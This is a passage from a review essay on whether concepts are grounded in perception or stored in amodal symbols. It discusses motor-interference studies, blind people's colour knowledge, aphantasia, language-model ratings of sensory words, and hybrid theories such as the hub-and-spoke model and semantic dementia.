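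This is strong evidence that people can keep action words in mind for a few seconds without help from the motor system. It is weaker evidence about concepts, because people can remember four words by repeating the sounds to themselves. Montero-Melis and colleagues accept that motor interference might occur in tasks that require thinking about meaning, and cite two studies that reported it. However, one study found the interference only in accuracy, and the other only in speed.

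In *Action and abstraction*, Solana, Escámez and colleagues (2026) used a task that depended on meaning. Across eight experiments, 880 people drummed with their hands or feet and chose between two interpretations of a sentence. For example, "scoring a goal in soccer" could have the concrete meaning of kicking a ball into a net or the more abstract meaning of getting ahead on the scoreboard. If drumming with the feet disrupts the simulation of a kick, people should choose the abstract interpretation more often.

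The results varied between experiments. When Solana and colleagues pooled the data, they found that the effect depended on the delay between the sentence and the choice. After 15 seconds, people who drummed with their feet chose the abstract interpretation for 34 per cent of foot sentences and 29 per cent of hand sentences, as predicted, but drumming with the hands made practically no difference. After a fifth of a second, the effect was reversed. People who drummed with their hands chose the abstract interpretation for only 24 per cent of hand sentences, compared with 37 per cent of foot sentences, and those who drummed with their feet showed a smaller difference of the same kind.

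Solana and colleagues suggest that movement helps a simulation at first and competes with it later, but they call their conclusions preliminary, and they had not planned the pooled analysis in advance. The four preregistered experiments also provide much less support than the others. In these four, whether the moving limbs matched the sentence changed people's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with about 20 in two earlier experiments. In a separate study, the same team inhibited the hand area of the motor cortex with magnetic pulses and found no significant change in people's interpretations.

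### Patterns of brain activity

Recent studies look at how brain activity differs between concepts, not just which areas are active. The usual method is *representational similarity analysis*. Researchers record a pattern of activity for each word and calculate how similar each pair of patterns is (100 words give 4,950 pairs). They then check which theory best predicts these similarities.

*Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* describes three kinds of model that make such predictions. Taxonomic models, which are closest to the amodal view, group things into categories and subcategories. Word-based models use statistics on which words occur together in text. Experiential models compare things on dimensions such as colour, sound, movement and emotion. A violin and a flute are close in a taxonomic model because both are musical instruments.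 In an experiential model, a violin may also be fairly close to a saw, because people move one arm back and forth to use either one.

In 2022 Leonardo Fernandino and colleagues reported that an experiential model predicted the similarities in brain activity much better than taxonomic or word-based models, which added little to its predictions. Researchers have since found the same advantage in people with aphasia (a loss of language after brain damage) and in a comparison group. Experience therefore seems to strongly influence how the brain organises concepts. But Fernandino and colleagues found this organisation in areas that combine information from several senses, where amodal theorists would also expect concepts to be stored.

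Other studies have found matches in sensory and motor areas. *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories* reports that models that included experiential information matched activity in the left precentral cortex, which contains motor areas, and in parts of the temporal lobe. The word-based model matched activity in other parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. But *Indirect experiential grounding* reports that similarities between abstract scientific concepts, calculated from text, match activity in visual and motor cortex. So the type of model does not reliably indicate whether the activity it matches is in a sensory area.

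The models also overlap in what they measure. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* points out that words often appear together because the things they refer to occur together, so word statistics carry some information about experience. Experiential models typically rely on people's ratings of words. Someone whose concepts were entirely amodal could still report that colour is important for lemons, and her ratings would go into the model.

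Even a perfect match would not reveal the format of a concept. One paint shop might keep a dab of every colour on a card, while another lists how much of each pigment every colour contains. The entries for crimson and scarlet would be similar in both shops, although only the first shop's records look like the colours. Similarly, if a researcher can tell from brain activity that a person is thinking about something red, the activity contains information about colour, but that information could be in a perceptual code or in amodal symbols. The brain might not even use it.

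### Does it depend on the task?

Sensory and motor systems seem to matter more in some tasks than in others. In 2008 Tomasino and colleagues found that stimulating the motor cortex affected how people processed action verbs when they had to imagine the action, but not when they read silently or judged how common the words were. In 2017 Ostarek and Huettig found that low-level visual processes played a causal role only when a task required visual information. These findings fit the evidence that people rely on word associations when those are enough to answer a question.

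If the motor system contributes only when a task calls for it, whether its activity is part of the concept depends partly on how "concept" is defined. Machery would often treat what people know about the movement of kicking as background knowledge, whereas Barsalou would count it as part of the concept. Barsalou could say that someone reading "kick" in a list of words has less need to simulate the movement than a football coach working out why a player keeps missing the goal.

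## What can people know without the relevant experience?

A woman who has been blind since birth can know that lemons are yellow, but she can't re-enact seeing one. If a concept of yellow consists of re-enacted colour vision, she should lack the concept or hold it in some other form. John Locke expected people born blind to lack it. He thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow while believing that the word described their texture, as Kim, Elli and Bedny recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019).

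Studying blind people is a good test of whether visual simulation is necessary for knowledge, but it can't show whether sighted people use it. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes that a simulation could contribute to knowledge without being strictly necessary for it. Blind people may know by other means what sighted people know partly through visual simulation.

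### Animals and bananas

Kim and colleagues gave the names of animals, in Braille or print, to 20 adults who had been blind since birth and 20 sighted adults, and tested another 35 sighted people online. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They also picked the odd one out of three by shape, and said whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

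The groups largely agreed about size, shape and texture, but much less about colour. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. In the sorting task, the researchers calculated how often each group put any two animals in the same pile. These figures correlated between the groups at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. The squared correlations show that the groups shared 66 per cent of the variation for shape, 59 per cent for texture and 12 per cent for colour. For example, sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, while the blind group formed no consistent colour piles.

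Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. If blind people instead remembered descriptions, they should know most about colour, which was the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, whereas their labels for shapes were long and varied. Yet blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour.

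The errors fit this explanation well. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Blind participants were also more likely than sighted ones to say that sharks have scales, which one would infer from sharks being fish. This is correct, though the scales are too fine to see easily.

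Locke had another explanation, which Kim and colleagues can't fully exclude. Blind people know shapes by touch, so they learn more from being told that something is round than from being told that it is white.

In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two colleagues studied knowledge of colour more closely in 20 blind and 19 sighted adults. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They drew similar distinctions among invented objects on an imaginary island, such as green gems that the inhabitants used for power. Because these objects were invented, the sighted participants couldn't answer by remembering them.

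In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this work by asking 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups thought a fairy tale book would have more colours than an instruction manual, and fruit sweets more than painkillers. A sighted participant explained that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant reasoned that colours attract children's attention. Individual blind participants' answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted participants.

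Blind people also know how colours relate to one another. According to BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019), they know that orange is more like red and yellow than like green or blue. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018), people who had been blind from an early age shared sighted people's impression that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly. But blind people may make less use of what they know about colour. Connolly and colleagues found in 2007 that they paid less attention to colour when judging how similar things were, even if they could say that bananas are yellow. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) describes earlier research in which blind people varied more than sighted people in how they categorised colours, apparently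 because they had different experience with colour words.

### Where the brain represents colour

*Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared sighted people with people blind from birth or soon after. In both groups, an area near the front of the left temporal lobe represented the colours of objects. The visual cortex did so only in the sighted group. Wang and colleagues conclude that the brain has at least two forms of knowledge about objects, one derived from the senses and one from language and reasoning.

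However, blind and sighted people don't use the front of the temporal lobe in quite the same way. Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied words such as "red" and "rainbow" in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*. Colour words increased activity in different parts of this region in the two groups, according to BPS Research Digest.

Results were more uniform for other visual concepts. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024) scanned 21 blind and 22 sighted adults while they judged how similar pairs of words were in meaning. Verbs such as "sparkle" and "glow" produced similar activity in both groups, in a part of the left temporal lobe that responds to words for events. In the sighted group, no kind of word raised activity in early visual areas above its resting level.

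This is hard to explain on the perceptual view, because comparing a flash with a sparkle seems to require visual detail. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that a task requiring vivid imagery, such as picturing a sparkling pond, might still engage the visual cortex. Spoken words did activate early visual areas in the blind participants, but that activity may not be visual, because the visual cortex in blind people often takes on other functions, including language.

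In sighted people, colour knowledge in the visual cortex seems to depend partly on language areas. In *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 33 stroke patients grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and asked whether each one is normally red. Some patients had damage to the nerve fibres between a language area in the temporal lobe and the visual cortex. The worse the damage, the less closely activity in the visual cortex matched the similarities between the foods' colours. Patients with worse damage also tended to know less about the colours of objects.

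This is a correlation across 33 people with varied injuries, so other damage may have contributed, although Liu and colleagues controlled for several alternatives. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) report in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* that monkeys represent the colours of objects without a developed language system, so a brain doesn't need language to represent such knowledge.

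### Two readings of the same results

Amodal theorists see shared knowledge that does not depend on which sense it came through. Bedny (2025), in *Causal Knowledge in Semantic Networks*, proposes that people acquire amodal representations of living things equivalently from language and vision, and that these representations contain causal knowledge, for example about illness. "Equivalently" is too strong for the details of animals' appearance, because the two groups sorted animals by colour so differently. It fits more general knowledge better, such as the expectation that two strawberries will be the same colour.

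Perceptual theorists reply that vision is only one source of grounding. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, explain that researchers now also count emotion, sensations from inside the body, language and social life as sources. A blind cook knows lemons by their smell, sourness and pitted skin, so she may simulate a lemon in as much detail as anyone, but without the colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* explores this idea by comparing how early-blind and sighted people associate words with six senses, including touch.

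Some evidence suggests that blind and sighted people's concepts reflect their different experiences. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, participants had to convey the meanings of words using only gestures. Blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but there was no such difference for objects that people do handle.

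Colour is harder for the perceptual theorist to explain, because nothing in touch or hearing corresponds to it. A woman born blind who knows that orange is closer to red than to green must have learned this from language. She could re-enact hearing the words, but "orange" sounds no more like "red" than like "green". The sounds are as arbitrary as amodal symbols in this respect, so something else has to record how close the colours are.

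She might instead think of colours as places around a circle, using the same format as her knowledge of space. If so, keeping her spatial memory busy should make it harder for her to compare colours, more so than to compare, say, the meanings of two abstract words. That result would support the perceptual view. If researchers never found such interference, whichever sense they kept busy, an arbitrary code would become the more likely explanation.

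The amodal reading would be weakened if the brain area that Wang and colleagues found in both groups organised colours in unrelated ways in sighted and blind people. For example, red might be close to orange there in sighted people but not in blind people who knew just as well that the two are similar. The groups would then share a brain area but not a representation. The perceptual reading would be weakened if researchers temporarily disrupted the colour areas of sighted people, who could still compare remembered shades of lemons and limes as finely as before.

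If a perceptual theory counts every source of knowledge as grounding, including any sentence a person hears or reads, then no result from blind people could count against it. Agreement between blind and sighted people also doesn't show that they store their knowledge in the same format, since two people can hold the same information in different codes.

### People without mental images

Roughly one person in a hundred reports having no voluntary visual imagery, a condition that the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues named *aphantasia* in 2015. People with aphantasia can see lemons and know that they are yellow, but say they can't picture one. This doesn't refute Barsalou's theory, since he allows for unconscious simulation.

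But because Barsalou allows simulations to be unconscious, evidence from people with aphantasia does little to support or undermine his theory. He can say that their simulations are intact but unconscious if they know as much about lemons as everyone else, or impaired if they know less. To test whether their knowledge depends on simulation, researchers need a sign of simulation that doesn't rely on what people report.

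One such sign comes from a 2018 experiment by Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson. People tried to imagine a coloured pattern and then saw a different pattern with each eye. Most people are more likely to see the pattern they have just imagined, but trying to imagine a pattern had no such effect in 15 people with aphantasia. So they differ from other people in more than how they describe their experience. They may still simulate automatically when they aren't trying to imagine anything.

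In 2025, Chang and colleagues scanned people with aphantasia while they tried to imagine simple patterns. The researchers could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which pattern each person was trying to imagine, so the visual system can represent something without a conscious image. In other people, this activity resembled the activity produced by seeing the pattern, but the researchers detected no such resemblance in people with aphantasia. If unconscious simulation is like this, it is doubtful that it counts as re-enacting perception.

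Barsalou's appeal to unconscious simulation can be tested with tasks that psychologists already use. If he is right, people with aphantasia should recognise a picture of an eagle with outspread wings faster after reading about an eagle in the sky. They should also find it harder to judge whether lemons can be yellow while remembering a picture. If they showed both effects, deliberate imagery could not explain them. If they showed neither, and still knew as much as other people about eagles and lemons, visual simulation would not be necessary for that knowledge.

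### How much can a model learn from text?

Friedrich and colleagues doubt that a language model knows what "red" means, since its words refer only to other words. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem. Researchers can still use such models to measure how much sensory information language carries.

For a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues had language models rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used, such as how strongly one experiences a thing through sight or through movements of the foot. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant something is. They matched less well on scales for the senses, and worst on scales for movement. On visual scales, the models trained on images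 gave ratings closer to people's than the text-only models did.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced all four models. Later research on other models gives less clear evidence that training on images helps. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), models trained on images did no better than comparable text-only models on a test of sensory words, and sometimes did worse. BERT, an older text-only model, got the best score, 72 per cent.

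Text carries more information about some sensory properties than others. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, based on how people use the word. Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025), in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, tested how well the lists from BERT and a simpler model, Word2Vec, could predict people's ratings of the sensory properties of things. The predictions were very good for shape but more modest for brightness. Giving the models a phrase such as "the brightness of charcoal" instead of "charcoal" alone did not improve the predictions.

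A more recent paper, *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), compared describing colour blindness to models with changing the colours they see. It used a test in which people arrange 15 coloured caps by hue, and colour-blind people make characteristic mistakes. Image-trained models arranged the caps like people with normal colour vision. When told to answer as a colour-blind person and given details of the type of colour blindness, they reproduced only part of the expected pattern. When the researchers changed the colours to match what colour-blind people see, without any such instructions, the models made the expected kind of mistake in 54 to 59 of 60 trials.

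These studies show what information is available in text or images, but not which format people use. If a computer can predict the shape of a lemon from patterns in text, a person could in principle learn it that way too, but she may have learned it by looking. Most of the people who wrote the text could see, so the models are partly recovering what other people perceived. A model may also fail to find information that is in the text.

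People also don't learn everything language could teach them. Hauptman and colleagues gave their questions about colourful objects to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as text-only. Its answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. GPT-4 can also correctly label aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink, while many blind adults don't know that polar bears are white. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise far more individual facts than a person can, whereas people rely more on general ideas about why things have the colours they do.

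## Can a concept use both kinds of representation?

Blind people's knowledge of colour is hard to explain if concepts consist only of re-enacted perception. But if the senses contribute nothing to concepts, it is hard to explain why the patient J.R. had trouble with the names of noisy things after damage to an auditory area. A hybrid theory, on which concepts draw on both modal and amodal representations, might account for both findings. Friedrich and colleagues call a hybrid view the most widely accepted one today.

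They support this with citations rather than a survey, and other reviews support it only partly. When Barsalou reviewed a collection of 15 articles on concepts in 2016, he found that none of them tried to build concepts out of sensory and motor records alone, but he still doubted that the brain contains amodal symbols. Mahon had declared in 2015 that the question was settled in favour of an amodal format, whereas Barsalou treats it as open in his 2026 encyclopedia entry. Even the common framework that Friedrich and colleagues propose for the field includes only two mechanisms, simulation and the use of concrete representations to think about abstract things. Researchers broadly agree that concepts draw on several sources, but they disagree about whether any of these is amodal.

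Hybrid theories also differ in how they combine those sources. A carpenter's concept of a hammer, for example, draws on her knowledge of what hammers look like, how to swing one, the bang it makes, the word "hammer", and the use of hammers to drive nails.

### An abstract core

Mahon and Caramazza's *grounding by interaction* is the closest of these theories to the classic amodal view. In this theory, the carpenter's concept of a hammer is an abstract core, stored in an amodal code. Her motor system stores how to swing it, and her auditory system stores her memories of the bang. When she sees a hammer, the core becomes active first, and activity then spreads to the other systems if the situation requires it. It might spread a long way if she is about to drive a nail, and hardly at all if she is checking an inventory.

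The carpenter uses the core to judge whether something is a hammer, although the theory doesn't specify a rule for this. If a stroke damaged her motor system, she would still know what a hammer was, but her concept would be poorer. If the stroke damaged the core instead, she might be able to swing a hammer that someone put in her hand without knowing what it was for.

Mahon calls this order of events the default explanation, and argues that his opponents must refute it before their own theories deserve consideration. Barsalou objects that the amodal view then gets credit whenever a prediction of the perceptual view fails. If the motor cortex shows no activity while someone reads "hammer", that is not direct evidence of an amodal symbol. He also complains that nobody has described how the core works, and calls amodal concepts "black holes in conceptual space". This complaint is fair, because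 although the core presumably represents the fact that hammers drive nails, the theory doesn't explain how, or how much a person could work out from the core without her memories of hammering.

### A hub connected to the senses

The *hub-and-spoke* model is more specific, because researchers have built it as a computer simulation. *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues, 2017) describes a network in which separate groups of units, the spokes, represent what a thing looks like, how it sounds, its name, how people handle it and so on. Every spoke connects to a central group of units, the hub.

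Researchers train the network by giving it one kind of information about an object, such as a hammer's shape, and having it produce the others, such as its name and sound. Each spoke takes a turn supplying the input, which has to pass through the hub to reach the other spokes. Training adjusts the connections until the outputs are correct. The researchers don't specify the patterns of activity in the hub, but hammers and mallets come to produce similar patterns there because they have similar uses and make similar noises.

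The spokes are in the brain's sensory, motor and language areas, and the hub is in the front parts of both temporal lobes (the anterior temporal lobes). The carpenter stores her knowledge of hammers partly in the spokes and partly in their connections with the hub. If she hears a bang from the next room, the sound spoke responds first, then the hub, then the spokes for appearance and use. According to Lambon Ralph and colleagues, the hub region may make broad distinctions between kinds of things about 120 milliseconds after something appears, and more detailed information becomes active there from about 250 milliseconds. Something counts as a hammer because its pattern in the hub is close to those of other hammers.

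The spokes could also connect directly to one another, as they do in some rival theories. Lambon Ralph, Sage and colleagues argue in an earlier paper, *Coherent concepts are computed in the anterior temporal lobes* (2010), that direct connections would not be enough. They imagine a category whose four members have the features ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. No feature is common to all four, and they say that a network without an intermediate layer can't group them. But a simple prototype rule can, by giving each feature a weight of 1 and accepting anything that scores at least 3.

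Their argument works better when the importance of one feature depends on another. Suppose a workshop puts red handles on heavy steel and light rubber hammers, and blue handles on light steel and heavy rubber ones. No rule that adds a score for weight to a score for material can predict the handle's colour. A network needs intermediate units that respond to combinations, such as heavy and steel. But these units could be in several places, each joining two or three senses. The main evidence that people have a single hub comes from a rare disease.

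### Semantic dementia

In *semantic dementia*, both anterior temporal lobes waste away, and people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. Their perception, reasoning and memory for events stay normal or nearly normal until late in the disease, according to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*. One man with the condition could still direct his wife along a country route they had not driven recently, but on the way he pointed at some sheep and asked her what they were.

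The loss affects words, pictures and sounds alike, and nearly every kind of concept except simple numbers. Lambon Ralph and colleagues report that, whichever sense a task involves, whether a patient gets an item right can be predicted from how familiar the item is, how typical it is of its category and how specific the question is. Patients may still know something about horses when they know very little about buffalo, or remember that a camel has a mouth but not that it has a hump. If people kept a separate store of knowledge for each sense, and the stores had nothing in common, there would be no obvious reason for patients to fail on the same items in every sense.

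The hub-and-spoke model also predicts that patients with a damaged hub will rely too much on appearance when they classify things, because the hub lets people classify things that don't look like other members of their category. Lambon Ralph and colleagues tested this in 2010 by asking six patients to pick out the members of categories such as cats. The choices included a typical cat, a hairless sphynx cat, a chihuahua (which looks rather like a cat), and unrelated things such as a train.

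As predicted, patients wrongly left out members like the sphynx and included non-members like the chihuahua. All six were worse than healthy people at rejecting the lookalikes. On average, patients made a perfect selection on 41 per cent of trials, only left out members on 19 per cent, only included non-members on 22 per cent, and made both errors on 18 per cent. They never chose the unrelated items, so they weren't guessing. A carpenter with the disease might similarly accept an ice axe as a hammer and reject a hammer with an unusual head.

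Patients also have trouble forming new concepts. In *The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge*, Hoffman, Evans and Lambon Ralph (2014) taught them to sort abstract pictures into two categories. No single feature reliably identified the category, so people had to combine several, but the patients tended to rely on individual features. This suggests that the damaged region helps to combine information. However, the information was all visual, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the same region combines information from different senses.

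The computer model reproduces the general course of the disease. As researchers gradually remove the hub's connections, the network gets worse at every task that passes information between spokes. A version with the hub split into two halves also does much better when all the damage is in one half than when the same amount is spread over both. Patients and monkeys show the same difference, although researchers already knew about it when they built the model.

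Experiments on healthy people also support the hub-and-spoke model. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* reports that magnetic stimulation of the anterior temporal lobe makes people slower to name atypical things but not typical ones. Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe another experiment in which stimulating this region slowed naming in all categories, while stimulating a parietal area that represents skilled actions slowed the naming of man-made objects. The model predicts both results, since all concepts use the hub but the concept of a hammer depends more on the spoke for skilled action than animal concepts do.

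Not everyone accepts that the hub is in the anterior temporal lobes. *The perirhinal cortex and conceptual processing* points out that semantic dementia causes widespread damage, so it is hard to tell which damaged area is responsible for the loss. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* found that damage near the tip of the temporal lobe was associated with difficulty naming things, while difficulty matching words to pictures was more closely related to damage further back. The anterior region might then be more important for finding words than for knowing what things are, though that would not easily explain why patients choose the wrong cats.

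Barsalou adds that Fernandino and colleagues did not find the anterior temporal lobes among the areas that combine information across many concepts. This is only weak evidence against a hub there. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* explains that ordinary brain scans often miss activity in the middle and lower parts of the region, partly because the magnetic field is uneven there.

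### Is the hub amodal?

A brain region can connect all the senses without using an amodal code. Barsalou suggests that the anterior temporal lobes may contain *multimodal compressions*, which summarise information from several senses and retain some of it, rather than arbitrary symbols that can work without the senses.

Suppose the spokes encode how loud a tool is and how forcefully it is swung, and that a hammer scores 8 on both, a mallet 6 and a screwdriver 1. The hub could store just one number for each tool (8, 6 or 1) and recover both scores from it. Tools with close numbers would be alike, even though the number itself would be neither a loudness nor a force. Arbitrary labels, such as 52, 7 and 31, would still distinguish the tools, but they would no longer show that a hammer is more like a mallet than like a screwdriver.

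By this standard, the hub in the computer model contains compressions, because similar things produce similar patterns in it. In the 2017 version of the hub-and-spoke theory, the hub and the spokes represent a concept together, which doesn't fit Barsalou's description of such theories as placing stand-alone amodal symbols in the anterior temporal lobes. But similarity in the hub differs from similarity in how things look or sound. The hub has to put a sphynx closer to a Burmese cat than to a chihuahua, whatever they look like. Whether such a code is modal depends on how one defines the word.

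Brain scans that show the same area responding to the word "hammer" and to a picture of one don't settle the matter either. Barsalou points out that both could activate the same visual memory of how a hammer moves.

It is easier to test whether the hub can work alone. Patients with damage where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, outside the hub, have most trouble with man-made things that people handle. This suggests that the hub needs the spokes to represent a hammer fully. But Negri and colleagues found that some stroke patients could recognise objects that they could no longer use properly, so simple recognition may not require the spokes.

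The kind of representation may also vary within the hub. Some patients with anterior temporal damage understand abstract words better than concrete ones. According to *The meaning of ‘life’ and other abstract words*, one explanation is that semantic dementia destroys knowledge of how things look, which would make the damaged region partly visual. Lambon Ralph and colleagues now describe a graded hub, in which the parts with stronger connections to vision respond more to pictures and concrete concepts, and the parts with stronger connections to language respond more to spoken words and abstract concepts. Only the centre responds about equally to everything.

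### Words first, simulation later

In 2008, Barsalou and three colleagues proposed a different kind of hybrid, the *language and situated simulation* theory. On this theory, the carpenter stores both simulators and associations between words. When she reads "hammer", words such as "nail" and "saw" quickly become active. A simulation of hammering also begins, but takes longer to develop. If someone asks her whether a hammer is a tool, she may be able to answer using the word associations alone.

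A camper who wonders whether a stone would do as a hammer can't rely on word associations, because "stone" and "hammer" are not closely associated. She has to simulate hitting a tent peg with the stone. People can use word associations to answer easy questions about what belongs to a category, but they need simulation for harder ones. Damage to the camper's language areas should take away her quick answers but leave her able to judge the stone. Damage to her visual and motor systems should have the opposite effect.

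A brain-scanning study by Kyle Simmons and colleagues, also from 2008, supports the proposed order. When people thought of properties of things, their early brain activity overlapped with activity during a word association task, and their later activity overlapped with activity while they imagined situations. But the order may depend on context. Barsalou accepts that a rich representation can be available immediately when a text has already described the relevant situation. For example, someone who has just read about a man building a shed may not need to wait for a simulation when they reach the word "hammer".

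Barsalou doesn't regard this theory as a mixture of modal and amodal representations, because people remember the words themselves as sounds, mouth movements and visible shapes. But the sounds of words don't resemble what the words stand for, as with the colour words that a blind person remembers. Arbitrary symbols therefore have a large role in the theory's account of thinking, even though he denies that they are amodal.

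### Different formats for different concepts

The philosopher Guy Dove argued in 2009 that a single format is unlikely to suit every concept. Most of the evidence for simulation concerns things that people can see or handle, such as hammers, but the concept of an odd number seems to depend much less on any particular sense. On Dove's view, known as *representational pluralism*, people store knowledge in both modal and amodal formats, and the concept and the task determine which they use.

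People can also use different formats to understand the same word in different sentences. Understanding "she hammered the nail" may involve simulating the movement, while understanding "she hammered out an agreement" probably involves much less simulation. In a 2010 study by Saygin and colleagues, visual areas that respond to motion were more active when people processed a sentence about a horse crossing a field than one about a hiking trail crossing it.

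On a pluralist view, the formats become active in no fixed order, and no single rule determines whether something belongs to a category. A person might identify a hammer by its shape and use, and an odd number by dividing it by two. Damage to sensory and motor areas should affect concepts like hammers most, and damage to the amodal system should affect mainly abstract ones. The patients who understand abstract words better than concrete ones fit this prediction if their disease has destroyed visual knowledge. But semantic dementia more often impairs both kinds of concept, which suggests that they also depend on something in common.

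### Could any result prove a hybrid theory wrong?

Suppose researchers disturb the motor cortex while people judge the meaning of the word "hammer". Each theory could explain either outcome afterwards:

| Theory | If people become slower | If they are just as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding by interaction | They lost some of the motor information that enriches the core | The core was enough |
| Hub-and-spoke | The disturbance affected one of the spokes | The hub and the other spokes were enough |
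| Language and simulation | The task required simulation | Word associations were enough |
| Pluralism | The task used a motor format | The task used another format |

Studies of brain damage have the same problem. Barsalou suggests that patients who can't move properly may understand action words by using visual knowledge, undamaged brain areas that combine information, or associations between words. Any of these could be true, but together they can explain away almost every case in which a patient should have lost a concept but hasn't. He accepts that serious damage to one of the senses should have some effect on concepts. To find it, researchers would have to rule out these substitutes and use sensitive tests.

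The hub-and-spoke model has been more open to refutation than the others. Its supporters predicted that patients would reject the sphynx and accept the chihuahua, and they could have been wrong. It would also count against the model if damage to the hub destroyed knowledge of animals but spared knowledge of tools. Something like this happens after herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection that damages much the same region as semantic dementia. Survivors often know much more about man-made things than about living ones.

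Lambon Ralph and colleagues reply that the infection strikes suddenly and that patients then relearn some of what they have lost, whereas semantic dementia keeps getting worse. When researchers damaged the model's hub all at once and retrained it, it did better on man-made things than on animals, because animals resemble one another and are harder to tell apart with fewer resources. Gradual damage affected both equally. This explanation came after the patients' results, but it can be tested, since the gap between tools and animals should grow as patients recover. The gap disappears when patients have to distinguish between types of knife or breeds of dog, which suggests that their difficulty is with things that are easy to confuse.

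Supporters of the other theories could make them similarly falsifiable by saying in advance which tasks require simulation. For example, researchers could ask people familiar questions, such as whether a hammer is a tool, and unfamiliar ones, such as whether a hammer could hold a sash window open. Some people would answer while doing a task that kept their eyes and hands busy, and others while doing an equally difficult task that used neither. The language and situated simulation theory predicts that visual and motor interference should mainly affect the unfamiliar questions, since people can't answer them using word associations. If it didn't, the theory would be wrong about when people need to simulate. If the prediction held, Mahon and Caramazza would have to accept that the abstract core isn't enough for people to work out what else they could do with a hammer.

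## Why has the dispute lasted?

In the 1970s, two decades before Barsalou proposed perceptual symbols, psychologists were already arguing about whether people who picture something use a code like an image or a description made of propositions. One participant argued that experiments on behaviour could never settle the question.

### Many codes can produce the same behaviour

Psychologists can observe behaviour, but not the representations behind it. Behaviour depends both on how people store information and on the processes that use it. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that a theorist can therefore always compensate for a difference in how information is stored by changing the processes.

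Mental rotation is a good example. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether both drawings showed the same object. People took longer the further apart the two orientations were, from about one second when the orientations matched to more than four when they differed by 180 degrees. One would expect this if people turned an image in their heads at a steady speed.

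But a description can produce the same times. It could list the direction of each arm of the object in degrees, and a process could add 10 to every number, check for a match, and repeat. A 60-degree turn would take 6 steps and a 120-degree turn would take 12, so at 200 milliseconds per step, the larger turn would take 1.2 seconds longer. An image that turns 10 degrees every 200 milliseconds would give the same result.

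There is a general recipe for this kind of imitation. Let *f* be a rule that turns each image into its own description, and let *T* be a process that works on images, such as rotation. Then the process

*T*\* = *f T f*⁻¹

A descriptive theory can include an operation that turns a description into an image, rotates the image, and turns the result back into a description. The theory then predicts the same answers from people as the image theory does.

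Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. One objection was that the rule *f* has to work in both directions. If an image records the exact curve of a cup's rim and the description records only that the rim is round, nobody can recover the image from the description. The two theories then make different predictions about what people should be able to remember, and an experiment can test them. Hayes-Roth also denied that a descriptive model deserves equal credit just because it can account for the data that support an image model.

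The recipe also doesn't specify how long the steps take. Translating a description into an image and back should slow people down, unless the theorist assumes the translation is instantaneous. The process I invented, which adds 10 degrees at a time, avoids the translation but has another weakness.

An image of a turning object has to pass through the positions in between, but a list of numbers describing the object can change in one step. Adding 120 to each number is no harder than adding 10, so a theorist who proposes such a list assumes small steps only because people's response times require them.

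Anderson's argument shows that a rival explanation is nearly always available, though it may be a worse one. The argument also concerns only behaviour, so evidence from the brain might still help settle the dispute.

### Does it matter who predicted the result?

Barsalou holds that a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating it afterwards. For example, he recalls that many researchers were surprised when early brain scans showed activity in areas for vision and action while people thought about objects, because they had expected to find conceptual knowledge elsewhere.

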